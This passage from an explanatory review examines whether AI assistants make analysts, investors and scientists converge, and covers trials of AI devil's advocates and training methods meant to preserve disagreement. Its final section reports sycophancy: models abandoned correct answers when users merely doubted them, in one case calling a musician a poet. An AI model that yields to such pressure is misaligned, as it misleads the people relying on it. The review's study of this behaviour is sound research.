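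In the third study, Spiro compared average errors by subject. Before ChatGPT, human and model errors followed similar patterns across five subjects, with a correlation of 0.87, and both people and models overstated the chances of technology events by 25 points. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. Spiro infers that the models inherited people's existing biases, and suggests that forecasters who knew technology well may then have learned to correct for them. But only 60 questions fell in the later period, eight of them about technology, and randomly shuffling the data easily produced changes as large. Shared outcomes are a problem here too, because if few of the expected inventions arrived, anyone who had taken the forecasts seriously would look too optimistic.

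The possibility of inherited bias still matters because it would make an assistant least useful as a second opinion when analysts already share the same error. In 1973, a model trained on analysts' writing about Egypt would probably have produced the assessment that Egypt was too weak to launch an attack.

### Investors when ChatGPT goes down

When ChatGPT fails without warning, everyone who relies on it loses it at once, for reasons unrelated to the stock market. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) examines 21 such outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, lasting from 16 minutes to six and a half hours. It compares trading in each five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same stock at the same time of day over the previous five trading days, which controls for differences between companies and daily trading patterns. As a check, the study repeats the analysis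 as if each outage had happened a day earlier, and finds no significant fall in trading.

During the real outages, small investors traded 5.6 per cent less, so some of them were evidently using ChatGPT to trade. Stocks also moved together less:

| | ChatGPT working | ChatGPT down |
|---|---|---|
| Share of price movement within an industry that one common factor explains | 20.8% | 14.1% |
| The same share across the whole market | 17.0% | 11.4% |

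Volatility also fell, by 12 per cent for the company-specific part and 27.5 per cent for the market-wide part. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT is a "belief homogenizer", which turns small investors' scattered mistakes into one large mistake that nobody can diversify away.

That is what the theory of shared advice predicts, seen in a real market, if the numbers are right, but they look too big. It is hard to see how losing about a twentieth of small investors' trading could remove more than a quarter of market-wide volatility. The sample has 1.56 million observations, but all the stocks went through the same 21 outages, so a few quiet afternoons could produce much of the effect. The study also can't observe opinions, so it infers disagreement from unusual trading volume. It found no significant change in how one-sided small investors' orders were, although herding should make them more one-sided.

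*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025), an earlier study with the same design, reached a more favourable conclusion: trading with ChatGPT's help made prices more informative in the long run. Trading volume fell by about 6 per cent during eight outages in 2023, according to SMU, the Singapore university where the researchers did the work. Their working paper also found lower volatility during outages, but they took this as a sign that well-informed traders had stepped back.

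Xiaoxue He tries to settle the matter by looking at how prices moved afterward. Well-informed selling should predict a lasting fall, while overreaction should predict a fall that soon reverses. Small investors' selling predicted lower prices over the next few minutes and a rebound over three to five days, and this pattern was weaker during ChatGPT outages. However, their buying showed no such pattern, and the difference during outages was only marginally significant. Both studies find that investors use ChatGPT, but it remains unclear whether using it leads them to make the same mistakes at the same time.

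### Italian analysts without ChatGPT

Financial analysis is the closest of these professions to intelligence analysis. Financial analysts read documents, question people who may not be fully truthful, and publish estimates of a company's future earnings, which the company's accounts later confirm or refute.

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority unexpectedly banned ChatGPT over privacy, and the service returned on 28 April. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian companies, identifying their locations by the country codes of their office telephones. A quiet April at a company would have given both groups less to write about, so a drop among the Italian analysts alone points to the ban. The investment firm Mirova's summary, which has the same title, reports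 that the Italian analysts' likelihood of issuing a forecast fell by 10.9 per cent and the frequency of their forecasts by 29 per cent.

The published version, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues' *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), adds that forecasts became less accurate during the ban and relied more on information about the industry. The greater reliance on industry information goes against the fear of convergence. Analysts who lost their assistant seem to have fallen back on facts common to a whole sector, so the assistant may have been helping them say something specific about each company. But the abstract gives no measure of how far analysts' forecasts differed from one another, and some Italians could have got round the ban with software that disguised their location. Analysts who had just lost a chatbot for a month may also have done worse than analysts who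 had never learned to depend on one.

### More sources, and more sources in common

The effect on accuracy was the opposite when the data company FactSet added an AI system, Mercury, to its service in December 2023. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) examined 46,853 pairings of a report with a company it covered, from January 2022 to October 2024, and compared the change in reports that cited FactSet with the change in reports that didn't. After the launch, reports citing FactSet drew on 26 per cent more distinct sources, covered 24 per cent more topics and used 21 per cent more analytical methods. They also came out sooner after companies announced their earnings. Reports citing rival data companies showed no such shift, so an industry-wide trend is an unlikely explanation.

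Forecast accuracy fell relative to other analysts covering the same company. The decline came mainly from analysts who covered complicated sets of companies, worked in small teams, or revised several forecasts on one day. A simple machine-learning program that used the same information didn't lose accuracy. Xue and colleagues conclude that the information was fine but the analysts had no time to digest it. The new reports contained more conflicting evidence, which is harder to weigh.

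The researchers could see which reports cited FactSet but not who used Mercury. The share of reports citing FactSet also rose from about 25 to nearly 50 per cent, so some of the later reports came from new users, although the calculations adjust for lasting differences between analysts. The result should still worry an agency that judges its papers by the range of alternatives they contain, because an assistant can add alternatives faster than an analyst can weigh the evidence for them.

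ChatGPT may have helped in Italy while Mercury hurt in America because the two tools serve different purposes. Xue and colleagues point out that analysts mostly use general chatbots to condense text, whereas Mercury finds more text for them to read.

None of these studies measures whether analysts who share a tool come to agree. *Financial Data Providers and the Diversity of Market Opinions* (Coleman and Dyer, 2024) measures this for shared data services in the years before language models. Coleman and Dyer used the source notes in 595,642 reports from 2008 to 2017 to work out which data services each brokerage bought. They formed more than 1.36 million pairs of analysts who were forecasting the same company's earnings for the same year, so that an easily forecast company or a calm year couldn't alone explain a pair's agreement. Pairs whose data services overlapped by one standard deviation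 more made forecasts that were 14.67 per cent more similar, and they tended to publish closer together in time.

Analysts who think alike might work for firms that buy the same data services, so Coleman and Dyer also tracked pairs of brokerages as their subscriptions changed, and analysts as they changed employers. An analyst who moves to another bank gets that bank's data services regardless of her own preferences. In both tests, forecasts became more alike when the overlap in data services grew. Some of the effect in the job-change test may be due to the analyst's new colleagues and the new employer's house style.

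The average of analysts' forecasts, which investors use as a benchmark, tended to be more accurate when the forecasts drew on a wider variety of data services. This is only an association, but it is the closest workplace parallel to the harm that the theory predicts from convergence. These analysts shared only data, whereas an AI assistant also supplies the interpretation.

Analysts whose firms bought many services converged less, presumably because they could choose among them. So did the top-ranked "All-Star" analysts, whom the study treats as more likely to have private contacts with company managers. An intelligence analyst in direct contact with a source may be protected in the same way, as long as the assistant doesn't summarise that source's information for everybody else.

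### AI agents that trust their own evidence

One experiment from the Federal Reserve suggests that AI could reduce herding. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, replaced the people in classic trading experiments with language models. Each trader gets a private hint about what an asset is worth and sees what earlier traders did. A trader who ignores her own hint to follow the others adds no new information to the market, and if later traders do the same, the result is an information cascade.

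*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the models followed their private hint 61 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the setting, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for human professionals. Cascades appeared in at most 9 per cent of the models' decisions and about 20 per cent of the humans' decisions. When the researchers told the models to maximise profit, the models began to join profitable cascades, though they still passed up most of them, and also joined more of the cascades that lost money.

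This seems to conflict with the finding that models adopted wrong answers from a group of "experts". In the trading experiment, the experimenters gave each model a separate hint to weigh against the crowd's choices, which may explain the difference. Trusting those hints kept the market's information varied. This limits how far the result applies to a shared assistant, because analysts who give it the same reports will get the same answer even without herding.

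*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested this difference in simulated markets. Adding more language-model traders brought prices closer to the asset's true value. That benefit disappeared when the traders all relied on the same information, and misleading information could then make the market less stable than one where everyone traded at random. An agency might therefore preserve more disagreement by giving its teams different reports than by giving them different models.

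### Scientists and their choice of topics

Convergence can also affect which questions people ask. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project about 1.4 years sooner. But papers that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than other papers, and papers that built on the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to cite one another.

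Hao and colleagues looked for AI used as a research method, which mostly meant tools other than language models, such as older statistical methods for sorting data and neural networks that recognise images. Language models appear only at the end of the period they studied, and they call that part of their analysis preliminary. Scientists also use chatbots to write papers and, as the machine-learning conference found, reviews, but the study did not look for those uses.

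To measure the range of topics, the researchers used software to place each paper on a map according to the meaning of its title and abstract, then took the distance from the centre of a batch of papers to the farthest one. Papers that all mention neural networks may sit closer together for that reason alone. The 4.63 per cent figure compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't. Only 0.75 per cent of the papers used it, so the range of science as a whole can hardly have shrunk by that much. The researchers concede that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

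Their best explanation for the narrowing is that AI draws scientists to subjects that already have plenty of data. A tool that supplies missing data can do the opposite. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, including many that nobody had worked out in a laboratory. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on those neglected proteins then rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins with known shapes.

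An agency's assistant could draw analysts towards countries with many reports on file or towards countries with few. If it writes fluently about a country with thousands of reports and poorly about one with twelve, analysts under pressure to publish will drift towards the country with thousands. But if it can translate the twelve reports, which nobody had the language to read, some analysts may choose to work on that country instead.

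### How far these professions can stand in for intelligence

None of these researchers observed intelligence analysts, and it is not clear that anyone has published a field study of analysts using an AI assistant. An agency could have run one and classified the results.

The biggest difference between these professions and intelligence analysis is feedback. A financial analyst who trusts a bad tool finds out when the company reports its earnings, usually within months, and so do her clients. A Metaculus forecaster gets a score. An intelligence analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 70 per cent may never learn whether she was right, because the response to a warning can change what happens, as Israel's mobilisation in the spring of 1973 may have done. People who get quick, public scores can learn when to ignore an assistant. Without scores, analysts could keep deferring to it for years,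 so the forecasters' apparent independence is the finding an agency should be most cautious about applying to its own analysts.

Investors can see every financial analyst's forecast and notice when the forecasts cluster, whereas a minister usually sees only the coordinated intelligence estimate. Financial analysts can also win clients by disagreeing with the consensus, but an intelligence analyst who disagrees may delay a paper that her superiors want soon.

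The finding on shared data probably carries over best. Those analysts had quick feedback, public scores and a commercial reason to differ, and they still converged when they bought the same data. Intelligence analysts have their own secret sources, which may keep their judgments from converging, but they have fewer of the other protections.

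## Trials of AI that argues against a group or draws out its members

An agency that worries about shared advice could have its assistant argue against the answer analysts are settling on, or ask analysts who haven't spoken what they know, instead of answering their question. Experimenters have published tests of such systems since 2024. Groups that had them mostly talked longer or shared more facts, and in a few trials they made better decisions. It is less clear that the systems preserved disagreement. In the most successful trial, groups with the AI ended up agreeing more often than groups without it.

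### An advocate aimed at the AI's own advice

This line of work began with *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 350 people in 120 small groups predicted whether real criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction alone, saw a computer program's prediction, and discussed the case with their group. The majority's final view became the group's decision.

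The researchers deliberately made the program flawed by training it without any black defendants who had few earlier offences. It was correct for 48 per cent of such defendants, compared with 66 per cent of defendants overall. The researchers wanted to see whether a devil's advocate built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 would help groups decide when to trust the program.

The researchers tried four versions of the advocate. It attacked either the program's prediction or the opinion that most of the group had started with, and it either posted three short criticisms at the beginning or took part throughout. The versions that took part throughout first checked whether each new message analysed the case, then which side it supported, and replied only if it supported the side they were meant to attack.

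Of the four versions of the advocate, only the one that took part throughout and attacked the program's prediction made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or about 7 percentage points if groups were otherwise right around 60 per cent of the time. It only just passed the usual test of significance, and could be luck given that four versions were compared. The gain came mostly from defendants of the kind the program had been trained on. None of the versions significantly changed how often groups followed the program when it was wrong.

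Attacking the majority's opinion had no significant effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments weren't persuasive enough to move people who already agreed, or that the attacks discouraged them from talking. Discussions were shorter when the interactive advocate attacked the majority than when it attacked the program. Only 17 groups had that version, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

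If the difference is real, such an advocate might be useful in an agency where everyone has read the same assistant's answer. Analysts may find it easier to join in criticising the assistant's estimate of a 70 per cent chance of an attack than the same estimate from a colleague, because nobody in the room has to defend the assistant.

People in groups with the best version of the advocate rated their own performance lowest. They also found their teammates' contributions less precise and less useful than people without an advocate did. An agency that used a satisfaction survey to choose between advocates might well discard the one that worked.

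### A junior member's dissent in the AI's voice

A devil's advocate that attacks everyone's view doesn't help the person who already disagrees and is afraid to say so. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied that person directly. They put 96 Koreans into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and had them choose a team leader to promote and a contractor to hire. The instructions led seniors to prefer the safe option and the junior to prefer a bolder one. The seniors would also decide afterwards whether the junior deserved a bonus, so disagreeing with them seemed to carry a price. (Everyone got the same pay in the end.)

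Each group did one task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, posted a counterargument of its own after every eight messages, usually as a question. In the other half, the AI did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they could not tell which of the AI's objections came from a person.

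The researchers expected the private channel to make juniors feel safest. It did the reverse:

| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI made its own counterarguments | AI also relayed the junior's dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Pushed to the margins | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with how the group decided | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The interviews help to explain this. Some seniors disregarded the AI. One recalled, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Ignoring an objection that the AI had generated itself didn't dismiss anyone's opinion, but a junior who had written the objection watched three superiors pass over her view and couldn't say that it was hers. One junior who had expected the AI to get her view more recognition said that she felt a little intimidated when it didn't.

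The channel also had practical faults. Juniors had to wait for the AI's next turn, and the conversation might have moved on by then. One complained that the AI made her idea sound too formal. Juniors also had to follow the public discussion while writing their private messages. If a junior's best argument appeared under the AI's name, she was unlikely to get credit for it from the people deciding her bonus.

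With relaying, juniors typed about 709 characters, compared with 578 without AI, but they sent no more messages, and the increase was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. When the AI made its own counterarguments, juniors felt less marginal and more satisfied, though their sense of safety didn't improve. Some said the atmosphere loosened because they were no longer the only ones objecting.

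These ratings come from 12 juniors in each version. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that counterarguments raised satisfaction in 12 groups, but its safety rating from juniors is identical to the later paper's, so the two papers probably share those groups and aren't independent evidence. The tasks had no right answer, and about 80 per cent of decisions across the whole experiment followed the seniors' preference. One junior thought the group might as well decide without the AI if the outcome was going to be the same.

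### A facilitator that didn't know the answer

The most encouraging result comes from Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They gave 138 groups of three people (414 in total) a hidden profile task, in which each member has some facts that the others lack. Each group had to hire one of three professors. Each candidate had ten attributes, rated average, good or exceptional, and the right choice was the one with the most exceptional ratings. All three members saw the same four attributes of each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others didn't.

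A third of the groups worked without AI. In another third, each member had an AI facilitator whose messages only that member saw, and in the remaining third, one AI facilitator wrote to the whole group. Both kinds of facilitator could summarise what the group had said about each candidate, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate by naming the emerging favourite and making a case for a rival.

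The system checked the chat every ten seconds. When there was a new message, GPT-5 scored each of the three actions from 0 to 100 for how much it would help at that moment. Rapid agreement without objections raised the score for devil's advocacy. Live disagreement lowered it, as did a devil's advocate message in the last few turns. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote a message of that type in at most 75 words. If somebody posted while it was writing, the system discarded the message and scored the conversation again. The researchers chose 70 partly by testing the system on pilot conversations, so that it would draw out silent members without interrupting constantly.

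Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5 per cent) with either kind of facilitator. The facilitator did not receive the candidates' ratings, which suggests that an assistant might help analysts pool secrets it isn't cleared to read. However, the facilitator's instructions listed which attributes each member had private information about, so it could ask the right person about teaching or funding. An assistant in an agency would usually have no such list showing which analyst has the crucial report.

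The shared and private facilitators seem to have worked differently. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 for groups without AI. Groups with private facilitators revealed only slightly more than groups without AI (1.9), but they repeated facts that everyone already had about half as often. People preferred the shared facilitator, and some disliked the idea that the private one was telling each member something different.

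The experiment can't show that devil's advocacy caused the improvement. The devil's advocate reached 56 per cent of people with private facilitators and 76 per cent of those with a shared one. It appeared when groups agreed quickly, so comparing groups that had it with those that didn't would mostly compare hasty groups with slow ones. The summaries, which practically everyone received, are a strong rival explanation. They listed how many exceptional ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate, and the right candidate was by definition the one with the most exceptional ratings.

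There is also a result that matters more here than the headline. At any given length of discussion, groups with a facilitator exchanged nearly 60 per cent more messages expressing agreement with a choice, and they were much more likely to end unanimous. Córdova and colleagues give the second finding as odds ratios, but only one set of counts fits those ratios and their confidence intervals:

| Groups, out of 46 | No AI | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
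|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Still divided | 23 | 9 | 8 |

The trial counted a decision as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a divided group failed even if two members were right. Half the groups without AI were divided at the end, compared with fewer than a fifth of those using it. Among groups that agreed, 65 per cent were right without AI and about 70 per cent with it. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from groups agreeing more often, rather than being right more often when they agreed.

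For a hiring committee this is a clear success, because a committee has to hire somebody and most of the extra agreements were on the right person. An intelligence agency doesn't need unanimity, since a divided group can send the minister both views, with reasons. If the three or four extra groups that agreed on the wrong candidate had been teams of analysts, they would have confidently sent her a wrong conclusion.

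### A larger trial that found no better decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier, larger experiment with a more sobering result. In it, 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event, again with the facts divided among each group's members. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message urging everyone to share what they knew, and others had either a volunteer or GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds, kept track of pros and cons, and tried to make sure everyone was heard.

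Groups with GPT-4o shared more information, mainly because their least active members shared more. Their decisions were not significantly better, and neither were those of groups with a human facilitator.

Córdova and colleagues suggest that their system did better because it chose when to intervene and included a devil's advocate. That may be right, but GPT-5 is also a stronger model than GPT-4o, and the groups started from different positions. In the hiring task, each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so every group contained someone with reason to favour the right one, whereas in the city task everyone's facts pointed to the same wrong city. This difference mattered even without AI in the earlier experiment on hiring an airline pilot, where groups did far better when one member already preferred the best candidate than when all three preferred the same wrong one.

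Analysts who all got the same wrong answer from one assistant are in the same position as the groups choosing a city. The trial that found better decisions tested the easier case, in which members already disagreed and the facilitator only had to help the group use that disagreement. So far there is little evidence that a facilitator can correct a group whose members all start out wrong in the same way. Córdova and colleagues propose testing such groups next.

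### When advisers disagree in view of the user

Another way to supply dissent is to show people several AI advisers and let them see the split. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs on 50 yes-or-no predictions, about someone's income, a defendant's reoffending, or whether one person would want to see another again after a speed date. (Some of these people saw three advisers with human faces, names and a chattier style, which made no difference to how accurate they were or how far they followed the advice.)

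The advisers were small statistical programs, not independent language models. Each was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words. The experiment therefore isolates how people react when advisers disagree, but it gives little evidence of how often real assistants would disagree.

Predictions about income and dating were better with three advisers than with one, but predictions about reoffending were not. On income, the average rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent correct. Five advisers were no better than three.

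People's responses depended heavily on how the advisers split. The second column below gives the probability that the majority is right if five advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently. The other columns show how often people who first disagreed with the majority switched to its view.

| How five advisers split | Majority right, if errors are independent | Switched (income) | Switched (reoffending) | Switched (dating) |
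|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |

When one of the five advisers dissented, people were still more accurate after the advice than before it on all three tasks. When the advisers split three to two, accuracy did not improve significantly on any task, and people became less confident on two of them. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lost confidence to confusion, but some of it surely came from understanding the advice correctly. In a three-to-two split, two advisers on one side cancel out the two on the other, so the five opinions give the reader no more information than one would.

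In the trials with three AI advisers, when all three were wrong, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21 to 42 per cent of the time, depending on the task. When one adviser disagreed with the other two, they kept it 60 to 75 per cent of the time. This is the best evidence from these trials that dissent by a machine can protect a correct minority view.

A dissenting adviser also protected incorrect views. People who started with the wrong answer moved to the majority's right one 54 to 90 per cent of the time when the advisers agreed, but only 31 to 46 per cent when one dissented. Overall, people who initially disagreed with the majority were, if anything, slightly less likely to end up right if they had seen a dissenter. Seeing one made them more likely to keep their opinions but no better at judging when they should. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the splits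 arose on their own and the cases that divided the advisers were probably harder.

That trade-off may be acceptable to a minister who wants to hear from the twentieth analyst, but probably not if the aim is the most accurate average.

### Does a machine escape the weakness of role-play?

Human devil's advocates have two well-known problems. Listeners discount their arguments because they are playing a role, and the advocates risk annoying their colleagues. Chiang and colleagues hoped a language model would solve both by presenting "genuine opposing viewpoints" without social risk to anyone.

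The hope that AI would reduce the social risk of dissent was partly justified. An AI has no career to harm by objecting, and junior participants in Lee's study felt less isolated when it raised the objections. But some friction reappeared between teammates, as people in Chiang's most accurate groups formed low opinions of one another.

The claim that the AI's dissent is genuine doesn't hold up. The model in Chiang's experiment argued against whichever side the researchers told it to, like an assigned advocate. The seniors in Lee's trial treated the AI's objections as those of an assigned advocate, and some noticed that it shifted its position as the group's consensus moved. A person who did that would lose credibility too. None of these trials compared an AI dissenter with a person who sincerely held the same view, so the most important comparison from Nemeth's research is still missing.

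An AI can also persist in a mistake. Chiang's advocate sometimes repeated an argument until people stopped answering ("Let the devil dance by its own", one wrote), or kept asking for facts that weren't in the case file. It used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and current models argue far better. But better arguments also carry a risk, because an advocate that attacks every consensus will mostly attack correct ones.

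Suppose an agency's analysts are right in 80 drafts out of 100, and an AI challenges all of them. If it talks them out of one correct judgment in ten, eight right drafts become wrong. To make up for that, it must correct eight of the 20 wrong drafts, or 40 per cent, so it has to be four times as persuasive against wrong judgments as against right ones. Rhetorical skill alone won't give it that advantage, but facts the analysts overlooked might. An objection can also be useful when the draft doesn't change, if it makes the analysts less sure or prompts someone to recheck the evidence. None of the experiments in this section measured how often an advocate talked people out of right answers as well as wrong ones.

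A written checklist might provide much of the same benefit without an AI. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) tested this with 45 design students who were improving a website where residents report potholes and graffiti. Some students reflected on their first design, some followed written steps for thinking through conflicts between the people affected, and others used an AI that carried out the same steps and raised objections that people such as city staff might have. The checklist and the AI both led students to reconsider more and improve their proposals more than reflection did. The AI raised more conflicting points of view than the checklist, and students who used it came up with more new ideas and discarded more. The AI therefore added something to the procedure, at least in this small study, where the designs couldn't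 be marked right or wrong.

The last worry is that people will leave objecting to the AI. The limited evidence is mildly reassuring, since junior participants in Lee's study sent about as many messages when the AI was arguing as when it wasn't. But they had only 20 minutes, and a habit of silence could take months to form in an office where an AI objects to every draft. Córdova and colleagues warn similarly that groups could lose the ability to organise their own discussions.

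When the State Department dissents from a national intelligence estimate, its analysts can defend the dissent at the coordination meeting and later answer policymakers' questions about it. An AI assistant's objection has nobody to defend it unless an analyst adopts it, and analysts are less likely to do that if they have come to see objecting as the software's job.

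## Training and deployment methods for preserving disagreement

An AI objector intervenes once a group has begun to agree. Developers can act earlier by training a model to offer more than one explanation, and agencies can decide who consults the model, when, and with which reports. Researchers have tested most of the training and prompting methods without human users, by counting the different answers the models produce. The deployment methods change what people do, and the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

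### Rewarding variety as well as quality

Developers often finish training a model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the above-average ones more likely. If the answer "attack" always scores slightly higher than "bluff", the model gradually stops answering "bluff".

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes how answers are scored in training. Its method, DARLING, groups the answers by meaning, then multiplies each answer's quality by the share of the other answers that differ from it. Suppose a model explains X's troop movements eight times, giving attack as the explanation six times, bluff once and an exercise once. If attack has a quality of 0.9 and bluff 0.7, each attack answer scores 0.9 × 2/7, or 0.26, because it differs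 from two of the other seven answers. The bluff answer differs from all seven, so it scores the full 0.7. Training makes bluff more common until it loses the advantage of being rare. Unusual nonsense still scores low because its quality is low.

In a small Llama model, training for quality alone cut the number of distinct answers per prompt from 5.3 to 2.1. Training with DARLING, which also rewards variety, kept it at 5.5, and the answers also won more often when GPT-4o judged them. A larger Llama model, asked four times for one place to buy a leather wallet, answered Amazon every time. After DARLING training, it answered Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a similar method that measures variety by the volume the answers span in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings are close together.

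This method suits shoppers better than analysts. Each analyst sees one answer, so five of them might get "attack", "bluff", "attack", "exercise" and "attack" by chance. Their views would still differ, but not for reasons useful to a minister. The mix of answers also depends on ratings and rarity, so "bluff" might appear in a third of answers even if the probability of a bluff is not one third.

### Training for a list of answers

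An alternative is to train the model to put several explanations in one answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, did this with an algorithm that works as follows:

1. Take a question with a known answer, and have the model write K different answers (usually three), each with a probability that it is right.
2. Count the right answers on the list.
3. Subtract a penalty for badly judged probabilities: their Brier score, with an outcome of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
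4. Repeat for several attempts at the same question, and adjust the weights so that lists with above-average scores become more likely.

The objective is therefore to maximise

**reward = number of right answers − (1/K) × Σ (stated probability − outcome)²**

Suppose the model lists attack at 60 per cent, bluff at 30 and exercise at 10. If X attacks, the penalty is (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.09, which leaves a reward of 0.91. If X was bluffing, the reward is 0.71. If X seizes one border district, which isn't on the list, the reward is −0.15. Ordinary training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model that puts attack at 60 per cent scores best by answering "attack" every time. Under the reward described here, the model scores better by keeping bluff on the list and reporting its actual estimate of the probability.

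Puri and colleagues compared a small model trained this way with the same model trained to give one answer and a probability. They sampled the second model three times.

| Test | Score for right answers in a set of three | First answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis from a few symptoms | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% |
| Trivia with key paragraphs removed | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% |
| Short programming tasks | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% |

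For diagnosis, the list contained more of the right answers, but its top entry was right less often, so an analyst who read only the first line would be worse off.

The trivia test comes closest to intelligence work, because each question had one right answer and the model lacked some of the evidence. The model's list included the right answer less than 30 per cent of the time, yet its probabilities tended to add up to 100 per cent. An analyst who saw 60, 30 and 10 per cent would reasonably conclude that the list was complete, and stop thinking about the border district. Training also needs many questions with known answers, which agencies don't have for other governments' intentions. Every analyst who asks still gets much the same list, so the method reminds analysts of alternatives but doesn't stop them from settling on similar probabilities.

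### Matching the range of human opinion

*Pluralistic alignment* means training or designing a model to reflect people's disagreements. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims. An *Overton* model presents the range of views people reasonably hold. A *steerable* model answers faithfully from a viewpoint the user specifies. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as people in a reference group do.

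Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small Llama model to match the share of the public choosing each answer, using 1,506 survey questions. In one question, 54 per cent of Americans called education spending a top priority, 34 per cent called it important but not top, and the rest ranked it lower. The training reduced the average gap between the model's answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it had not seen. But a version trained on answers from a television quiz lost its creative ability, and Jo calls such side effects inherently unpredictable.

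*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method studied on more than 90 tasks. The model is given a description of a task, followed by examples in random order, such as one person's survey answers, and is trained to predict each example. Since many different answers can fit one description, the model does best by spreading its probability over all of them and then adjusting as examples arrive. The paper also reports that ordinary instruction training made models significantly worse at this kind of adjustment in 35 of 76 comparisons and better in only seven.

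An agency would have to choose a reference group whose opinions the model should match, and the obvious choice is its own analysts. In 2002 no American agency objected to the claim that Iraq had biological weapons, so a model that matched the agencies' opinions would not have produced an objection either.

A model can be trained to present several positions without counting who holds them. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for covering a set of reference views on each situation and for not repeating themselves. Their scoring software at first matched several of a model's sentences to the same reference view, partly because many views reused words from the question. They fixed this by masking those words and letting each view be matched only once. Their 3-billion-parameter model then scored 47 for coverage,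 while the same model without the training scored 27 when explicitly asked for several perspectives.

The reference views are the weak point. Language models wrote them and people reviewed them, so the training may reward views that models produce easily. A model also added views until every situation had at least five. That may be harmless for moral dilemmas, but a model that learns to give five views on every question will also do so for factual ones, such as whether a tube fits a rocket.

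### Making a model less sycophantic but not stubborn

A sycophantic assistant tells each analyst that she is right. Developers can train this out by rewarding a model for keeping a correct answer when a user objects. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a model still changes its answer when it should. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly calls Brendan Canty a musician, then calls him a poet after the user merely doubts the answer. In another, a model names the wrong composer and corrects itself after reading a reference note.

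Before any training, three of the four models tested gave up correct answers under pressure between 50 and 74 per cent of the time, and the fourth did so 17 per cent of the time. Training one Llama model to resist pressure on a fact-checking test cut that rate by 33 percentage points, but it also lowered by about 50 points the rate at which the model corrected its mistakes when shown evidence. Training for both goals at once helped, but each model still failed to improve on both in at least one of the four tests. An assistant should not change its answer because an analyst types "I disagree", but it should when the analyst pastes in a border sentry's report. A model trained only to stand firm may ignore both the objection and the report.

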